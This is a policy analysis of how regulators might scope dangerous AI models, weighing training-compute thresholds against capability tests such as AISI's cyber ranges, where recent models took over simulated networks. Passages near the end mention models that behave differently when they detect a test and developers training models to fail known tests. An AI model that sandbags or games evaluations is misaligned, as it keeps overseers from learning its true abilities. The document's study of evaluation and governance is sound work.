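The accord covers companies, so officials don't have to decide which models are dangerous before it applies. A signatory can't avoid its commitment by renaming a model or training it with slightly less compute. Unlike EO 14409's access period, the commitment also covers models that a company uses only internally.

Lutnick's directive named two models, which made it easy to apply. But it left out Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even though Anthropic's tests suggested that both could do what had alarmed the government. A general rule would avoid this problem if officials tested every model the same way. It could also cover developers that the accord can't because they didn't sign it, including Amazon, Microsoft and every Chinese developer.

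A company's commitment is also of limited use once others have copies of its model. Meta and Nvidia, for example, have published open-weight models. The companies can test the original models and watch for reports of misuse, but they can't monitor every downloaded copy or stop another company from retraining one.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

The directive worked because Anthropic kept the weights and could cut off access. Katherine Forrest, a partner at the law firm Paul, Weiss, warns in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (2026) that action after release won't always succeed, particularly with open-source models or when others have obtained the weights. A license requirement might stop the developer from distributing more copies, but existing copies would keep working. Such a requirement could also be harder to defend in court, because the export rules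 exempt widely disseminated software, and an open-weight model fits that description better than one on a company's own servers.

On 16 June, while Fable 5 was unavailable, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.2 for anyone to download. Stamos said it was only slightly behind Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks. He was sure it could do everything that had led to the action against Fable 5, though nobody had yet published tests of its security abilities. There was better evidence that Kimi K2.7, another open Chinese model, had such abilities. In Anthropic's tests, it found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produced the same exploit demonstration. Lutnick's letter had no effect on Kimi K2.7.

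## How well does training compute pick out the models of concern?

Kimi K2.7 could do what had alarmed officials about Fable 5, but it might well have fallen below a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that an earlier model in the series, Kimi K2.5, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about 6% of the threshold in EO 14110. Since regulators chose compute in 2023, for good reasons, developers have learned to get far more capability from each operation, and much of the computing now happens after the main training run or while people use the model. More compute still tends to produce a more capable model.

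### Why regulators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the fullest defense of using training compute. Training runs are so expensive that companies plan them carefully, so they know roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts. Calculating the total requires only a few numbers. A cloud provider can check it from how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or code. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer can tune a model to do worse on a particular test, but cutting compute without changing its methods produces a weaker model.

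Another advantage of a high compute threshold was that it exempted most universities and startups without a separate rule, because few could afford to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip. This protection is shrinking as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that computing performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a $70 million run would cost about $21 million three years later.

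Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's compute too. OpenAI did not publish the figure for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a data center, that the company had run between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of its top speed, the total was between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26, so even the low figure is above the order's threshold. But Epoch's table from May 2026 gives no estimate for many newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the public can't tell whether they are above or below 10^26.

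*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what should bring more scrutiny and what officials can measure. Training compute is very easy to measure, but the amount of computation is not itself what worries people.

### From prediction error to dangerous ability

Scaling laws provide the scientific basis for using compute. They describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as developers use more compute. In a simple form:

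loss ≈ a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and researchers find the constants a and b by training a series of smaller models. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Because the curve is smooth, a company can predict the loss of a very large model before paying to train it.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text is about breaking into computers, so you can't tell from a lower average which skills have improved. Small, steady gains can also produce what looks like a sudden jump. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 12% of attempts (0.9^20). At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 82%. Forecasters might use a scaling law to predict the improvement in single steps fairly well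 and still not foresee that the model would become good at hacking.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". They write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. The correlation between capability and risk depends heavily on circumstances, such as how many people want to misuse a model and how well their targets can defend themselves.

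Within a single developer's series, models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. Meta's Llama 2 scored 113 with 8.1 × 10^23 operations, Llama 3 scored 123 with about ten times as many, and the largest Llama 3.1 scored 129 with almost five times as many as Llama 3. But some of that gain came from better data and methods, which is a problem for compute thresholds.

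### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Better training methods and cleaner data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A fixed compute threshold therefore corresponds to a higher level of capability each year, and developers can train models below it that are as capable as those that once exceeded it.

The main early measurement, a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Ho's summary of the work for Epoch, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, adds that growth in compute had still mattered more than better algorithms over the previous decade.

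Later estimates are mostly higher and vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The average across levels, which are weighted subjectively, is about sixtyfold a year.

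The differences matter a great deal for a rule. Suppose a certain capability took 10^26 operations in late 2023:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed three years later | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.7% |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 0.1% |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 0.0005% |

The last row is hard to believe as a lasting trend. A single Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so one chip could train such a model in less than three weeks, but nobody is known to have come close to doing so. The highest rates probably describe how fast followers catch up just after a breakthrough, when they can copy methods and learn from the leader's model.

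All these estimates rest on little data. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and a line through three or four models can have almost any slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless reading of its own data could suggest a 5^12-fold improvement (more than 200 million-fold) in a year. Estimates can also agree while measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a skeptical review from February 2026, notes that three sources put the improvement at around three- or fourfold a year. But one of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the computation needed to run models, which can fall at a different rate from the computation needed to train them.

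*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer designs in small experiments and found that the gains from the most important improvements grew with scale. According to Epoch, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern continues at frontier scale, small developers gain less from new methods than large ones do, and the threshold weakens more slowly than the headline rates of algorithmic progress imply. That extrapolation is very uncertain, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the order's threshold.

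Even the low estimates are a problem for a fixed threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that officials would have to keep lowering it, and that dangerous models would eventually need so little compute that developers could train them on small, unmonitored clusters. To address this, an early version of California's SB 1047 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators later removed that clause, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

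### How GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest example of a newer model outperforming a larger predecessor. It scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the capabilities index, though Epoch AI estimates that it took about a sixth as much training compute. For comparison, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024.

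| Model | Released | Training compute | Capabilities index | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 137 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No |

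If EO 14110's threshold had still applied, OpenAI would have had to report GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the better model that followed six months later. The compute figures are uncertain, and Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, but the true figure would have to be more than five times the estimate for GPT-5 to have used as much compute as GPT-4.5. The margins of error on the index scores for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 don't overlap. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored too close together to rank, even though Kimi K2.5 used only about 1% as much compute as Grok 4.

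The index measures general ability on benchmarks, so it doesn't establish that Kimi K2.5 was as dangerous as Grok 4. Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer trained it with such tests in mind, and they don't measure writing quality well, for which GPT-4.5 had a good reputation. Still, compute is supposed to indicate general capability, and it is a poor guide to how these models rank on the index.

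OpenAI got better performance from GPT-5 than from GPT-4.5, with less training compute, by changing what it did after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Around September 2024, developers found a much better way to use the later stage, through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. In Epoch's simplified example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same performance by cutting pretraining to $20 million and leaving later training at $2 million.

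That tenfold saving comes from an earlier comparison, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). Epoch plotted how OpenAI's ordinary models improved with pretraining compute on a test of difficult science questions. From that trend, it estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1, the first reasoning model, which was probably built on GPT-4o. Training o1 had probably taken less than 20% more compute than GPT-4o. Across several tests and models, the gain was around tenfold but ranged from nothing to a hundredfold.

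The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A computer can also check whether an exploit breaks into its target, so hacking ability may improve faster than general scores suggest, without much increase in total training compute.

Epoch expected compute to keep mattering. It predicted that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5, once the company had learned to apply the new methods to larger models. Its *Trends in AI* still finds that compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

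### Learning from a larger model

Developers can also stay under a threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's ability with less compute. In an early case that Epoch cites, the student kept 97% of the original's performance and needed 3% of its compute.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines DeepSeek's distillation of its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Distillation can work with about 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes roughly 8 × 10^20 operations, a tiny fraction of the 3.5 × 10^24 that Epoch estimates for pretraining a Qwen model of that size. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 94% on a mathematics test, against 97% for R1, and 62% on a set of science questions,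 against 72%. To match the distilled model through pretraining alone, Qwen would have needed several times as much compute for the science questions and hundreds of times as much or more for the mathematics test.

Smaller student models benefit less from distillation. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 34% on the science questions. Distilled models also tend to do worse at recalling facts and on tasks unlike those they were trained on. Overall, Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more for a single narrow skill.

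Distilling a single skill is the worrying case for a rule about dangerous models, because an attacker who wants a hacking tool doesn't need it to do anything else well. A teacher model above the compute threshold can pass on its hacking skill to a student model far below it, and the student's developer would not have to report anything.

### Compute spent when a model is used

Earlier evidence showed that extra attempts and better tools can make an unchanged model more capable. Reasoning models use extra computation for the same purpose in every answer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. A model that uses 10^11 parameters therefore performs about 2 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^16 for one of 100,000. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one can't, but the model's training compute is the same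 in both cases.

Epoch tried to separate the effect of longer thinking from that of reasoning training by comparing two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Letting the newer version think at length made it produce 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The two effects contributed about equally to the improvement, but this is a rough estimate because it comes from only one pair of models.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include both training and inference compute, because developers can trade one for the other. It also notes that reinforcement learning requires less communication between machines than pretraining, so developers can more easily spread it over several sites. That would make training harder to observe from outside, and regulators originally chose compute as a measure partly because it could be observed.

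*Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing and proposed regimes, including the EU's AI Act, and found that none based any duty on inference compute. It lists four ways to build a frontier model while staying below a training threshold: scaling up inference, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an already trained model.

Inference compute is hard to add to the total because customers decide after release how long a model works on their problems, so the developer can't report the figure before training. A total across all users would mostly measure the model's popularity. A limit on each task makes more sense, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that models differ in how much they gain from additional compute, and that tests with a fixed budget can miss improvements in newer models. The same amount of compute per task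 might therefore make one model a serious threat while barely improving another.

### The dispute over a first filter

Heim and Koessler proposed using training compute as an "initial filter", not as the only basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs. A company whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine what else it had to do. If the model proved harmless, the company could drop its precautions. Heim and Koessler thought EO 14110 fitted this plan because it mainly required companies to report.

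In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research arm, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, calling the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her essay reviews research on scaling and plots scores from a public ranking of open models. Over about two years, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77%, and a growing number of much larger models scored below the best small one.

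This evidence is weaker than it looks because it concerns the size of models, not their training compute. A developer can use more compute on a small model by training it for much longer. By Epoch's figures, the smallest Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, took about 50% more compute to train than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the two scored about the same. A compute threshold would have avoided the error that a size limit would have made with that pair.

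Her argument about prediction has held up better. Regulators would need to know which abilities appear at which scale to justify a particular number, and nobody knew that. Her best example is the order's lower threshold for biological models. One protein model soon exceeded it by a factor of six but didn't seem to pose a clearly different risk from earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data, even if the finished model was good at biology.

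Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the threshold's purpose as a first filter. Mistakes matter less if crossing it only leads to a report and some tests, and every better measure they considered was harder to apply early. They expected the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually, and thought later training was unlikely to let a model match one pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute.

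That expectation now looks too confident. Eleven months after GPT-4.5 came out, Kimi K2.5 outscored it with less than a sixtieth of its compute, although better pretraining and perhaps distillation also contributed. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still the standard for comparison, argued that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most compute. That argument has a similar problem, because by September 2025, according to Epoch, most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs had grown much faster.

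A compute threshold can capture large models that are harmless and miss small models that are dangerous. Further testing can clear the harmless models but can't catch the dangerous ones, because models below the threshold don't reach the tests. Unlike EO 14110's interim conditions, the EU's AI Act allows for both mistakes. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

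A compute threshold can still help officials identify in advance the developers most likely to produce the first model with a new ability. Epoch doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can fully make up the difference through clever methods, so that first model will probably still come from a developer with a great deal of compute. A threshold is much less useful for finding the models that reproduce the same ability with less compute a few months later.

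### What should count toward the total

EO 14110 did not specify which operations counted as training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because the scaling laws described that stage. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute, and the largest share they knew of for a language model was 14%. Counting fine-tuning would also have meant measuring compute again every time someone adjusted a model.

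Reinforcement learning has undermined the second reason. Epoch cites an estimate that developers were increasing compute for this later training tenfold every four months. At that rate, compute for later training would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. Growth that fast can't last long, but a count that leaves out later training may now miss a large share of the total compute.

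The EU chose a broader definition. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has written. It doesn't mention the compute that went into training that other model. A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this, using the order's threshold of 10^26:

| What officials count | Added compute | Running total | Covered? |
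|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Training the teacher model | 2 × 10^26 | 3.05 × 10^26 | Yes |

Counting the compute used to train the teacher model toward the student's total would cover many of the capable distilled models that a compute threshold would otherwise miss, but it would also cover a tiny model trained on a few thousand answers from a very large one. A company that bought those answers from a competitor probably wouldn't know how much compute the competitor had used, either. Counting only the compute used to generate the answers is easier, but it leaves out most of what the student gained from the teacher.

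When one company fine-tunes another's model, it can be unclear who has to report. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. EO 14110 applied to any model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, whoever did the training, so the second company would arguably have had to report. The Commerce Department's proposed rule applied to a single training run of more than 10^26, and neither company conducted one. The final version of SB 1047 covered a fine-tuned model only if the original was itself covered and the additional training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. It would not have covered the second company's model, because both the original training and the fine-tuning used too few operations.

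Developers can also combine models. In a mixture of experts, a common design, each token passes through only some parts of the model. Hooker recommends counting the training compute of every part, since the final performance depends on them all. The total is harder to define when developers train several models separately and then average their weights or pool their answers. If a company merges four models that each took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the result exceeds the 10^26 threshold only if officials add the four together. An attacker can also pass a task through a chain of separate models, and the order did not specify whether to count their training compute together or separately.

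## Can tests of capability set the scope better?

A capability threshold is based on the abilities that worry officials. A hacking test can reveal that a small model can break into a well-defended network, however little compute the developer used. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that capabilities correspond more closely to risk than training compute does. It still recommends using both compute and capability thresholds, because tests come late, cost more and depend heavily on how the tester runs them. The best public evidence on such tests comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023.

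### From an ability to a passing score

Officials who want a capability threshold start by choosing an ability, such as hacking, and building tasks that require it. The simplest hacking tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI sorts its challenges by difficulty, from those a technical non-expert could manage to those that need an expert. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

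Each challenge tests one skill, while a real attack may take dozens of steps on many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish.

A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a harness, which is software that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. They also choose which hacking tools to give the model and how many tokens it can use on each attempt.

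Finally, officials decide what score puts a model above the threshold. That decision and the number of attempts can change whether a rule covers a model, even though the model is equally dangerous either way. Suppose a model takes over a network in 30% of attempts. If the rule covers any model that succeeds at least once, ten attempts give a 97% chance of covering this one (1 − 0.7^10), but three attempts give only 66%. If the rule requires success in most attempts, it will probably leave the model out.

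A developer or government can also define a threshold in words, as OpenAI does for its Critical level. A model can reach that level by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. This definition describes the danger clearly, but someone still has to decide which test results would show that a model can exploit "many" systems.

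### The UK institute's simulated networks

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

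The network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks it already had access to. The model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems, although it got stuck in the office part of the network rather than in the control systems.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A later version of Mythos Preview then solved both ranges, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports.

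AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defenses. The network has separate systems of accounts for corporate staff, management and research. It also encrypts or signs internal traffic and runs software that watches each machine for attacks. According to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, each model started on a connected machine without a valid account. It had to gain control of the research systems by recovering the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI gave the models this goal and no other guidance.

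AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
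| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the network's defenses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

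The institute also listed reasons for caution. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, the testers had turned off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first.

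These flaws weaken the case that Astra could take over a well-run company. They matter less for comparing the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results don't reflect what an ordinary user could do. Testing without safeguards is suitable for setting a rule's scope, since users often get around safeguards and the rule may need to cover a model's underlying ability.

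### How quickly a test stops separating models

A test is saturated when the best models all score at or near the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is better. In its April report on Mythos Preview, AISI warned that the models best at hacking would soon saturate its undefended ranges.

Zero Energy was part of the response, and it took five months to design, build and secure. The Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to go unsolved "for a lot longer". OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in less than five months, between July and November, so a test that takes as long to build as Zero Energy may be a generation or two behind when it is ready.

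ExploitBench is saturated too. It tests whether a model can write a complete, working exploit for a software flaw it has been told about. On 23 July 2026, the US and British governments' testing bodies used it to compare the Chinese model Kimi K3 with other models, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

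Saturation is a bigger problem for ranking models than for applying a fixed threshold. If a rule covers any model that can take over Zero Energy, it covers a model with a perfect score. But the August 2026 framework reportedly covers models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities, and officials can't use a saturated test to tell which of several models is the best. They also can't use it to tell whether the next model is far more dangerous than the last.

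Testers can get more out of an easy test by measuring speed and cost. Both Astra models had perfect records on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time. They can also include tasks that no model can yet do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests by a security company that asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

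| Level of difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite tasks leave room to measure future models. However, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard tasks than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard tasks than on the Medium ones. The levels evidently don't match how difficult the tasks are for models, so a threshold based on the level names could mislead officials.

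### What a score depends on

Officials can't measure a model's final capabilities until the developer has nearly finished it. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release, according to Constantin. OpenAI published its safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. If the results had shown that the weights needed better protection during training, it would have been too late to provide it.

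Testing an earlier version of a model gives more notice but may give the wrong answer about a later one. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete Cooling Tower, while the later version did so in three of ten attempts. On The Last Ones, the improvement from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates run from about 7% to 65% and from about 26% to 88%. A 50% threshold would place the first version below the line and the later version above it, even though these results don't clearly separate the two.

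The harness can matter as much as the model. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and that officials should consider the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and has an interest in alarming findings, although this finding undermines its own ranking of the models.

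A model's score can depend heavily on how the test is set up. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles unrelated to hacking, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organizer's standard harness and 99.9% with a different setup, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report. A threshold at 80% would cover the model only with the second setup.

The budget for inference compute has a similar effect. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so the model would have failed at least half of its runs if AISI had stopped them at 50 million.

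Testers could base the budget on what an attacker might spend. At $168 per run, a criminal group with $10,000 could pay for about 60 attempts on a network like Zero Energy, so a low limit on tokens would be hard to justify. An intelligence agency could spend far more. AISI also notes that a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the results, so even its highest scores may understate what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

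Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so they can score low on tasks they are able to do. More generally, a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

### Risks outside the test

The capability test in EO 14409 covers only hacking. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 separately assesses biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and the ability to improve AI systems, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes government research on chemistry and biology as well as hacking. A model might exceed the threshold in one of these areas but not in another. A compute threshold is less precise, but it can cover a large model whatever danger the model turns out to pose.

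A biological test would be harder to run than a hacking test. On a cyber range, a computer can safely check whether the model has recovered the password. Testers can't safely check a plan for a biological weapon by following it, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as expert judgments or harmless laboratory tasks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that the subject requires specialized expertise and involves information too sensitive to share widely. A hacking threshold may have come first partly because hacking is unusually easy to score.

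### Should the threshold be secret?

Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose its testing metrics, so developers don't know what their models have to do to become covered frontier models. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (Tech Policy Press) that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review. She accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but she wants the government to publish the types of ability that lead to designation, how strong the evidence must be, and how the NSA Director decides.

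De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, bases her proposal on export controls. For decades, those rules have included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of computer hardware, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. She suggests that officials do the same for AI, with a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests.

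The comparison is imperfect because an engineer chooses the length of an encryption key, but a developer doesn't choose how good its model will be at hacking. The Decoder reports that, in AISI's view, hacking ability is increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Even with a published capability threshold, a developer might not know whether its model would exceed it until training had nearly finished. Only a screen that developers can calculate in advance, such as compute, would fully meet De Mooy's demand.

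The NSA has good reasons to keep the tasks themselves secret. If the tasks leaked into a model's training data, the model could score well by remembering the answers. A developer could also train its model to fail known tests while leaving its hacking ability otherwise intact. And a foreign intelligence service that obtained them might learn which techniques the agency can recognize and which it has missed.

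Developers have less reason to game the test while the framework is voluntary. A company that wants to avoid designation can decline to submit its model, which is much easier than training it to fail. If Congress made testing compulsory, companies would have more reason to game it, and the case for keeping the test tasks secret would be stronger.

None of this justifies hiding the kind of ability that brings a model under review. OpenAI published its definition of Critical without publishing the answers to its tests. AISI described the layout of the Zero Energy network, the models' goal and the results, but a developer would need far more detail than that to rehearse on the network itself.

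Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Because AISI disclosed the misconfigured router, outsiders can allow for it when they interpret the Astra results. If the NSA's test had a similar flaw, a developer might never learn that an error had put its model over the threshold.

The US government has published some results, including the July assessment of Kimi K3, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation produced jointly with AISI. De Mooy cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments. If those reports are accurate, either the administration made an exception for this Chinese model or its instruction was narrower than they suggest.

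### Compute first, tests second

The Institute for Law & AI would use training compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which obligations apply. Its staff recommended this to a California working group in April 2025 (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025, *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*). Heim and Koessler's "initial filter" works the same way, and Transformer describes it as a two-stage system in which the government restricts a model only if tests show a danger.

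The design makes sense because the two measures have different weaknesses:

| | Training compute | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| When the result is known | Before training | After most or all of the training |
| Connection to danger | Indirect | Closer, but only for the abilities tested |
| Checking by outsiders | Possible from records of chip use | Requires extensive access to the model |
| Agreed method | Partial; no industry standard | None |
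| Ways to avoid coverage | Distillation and cheap later training | Training the model to fail known tests |

Under the combined design, a company knows before training that it will have to submit a model for testing, though it doesn't know what the result will be. This partly meets De Mooy's demand for predictability.

The design keeps the main weakness of a compute threshold, because officials never test a dangerous model that falls below it. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, warns that such a filter may also leave evaluators with too many large, benign models to test.

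A lower filter would help. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests a safety buffer, because changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Dividing 10^26 by 30 gives a filter of about 3.3 × 10^24. By Epoch AI's estimates, that filter would have included GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, and the March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3 would have been almost exactly at the threshold.

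Lowering the filter means testing more models, but automated tests are cheap to repeat. A dozen runs on Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000 in model usage. Building the range took five months, but testing another model on it takes relatively little extra work. Governments could give many models a short automated test and save slow, expensive expert red-teaming for those that do well. This would burden small developers only if the initial test required much paperwork.

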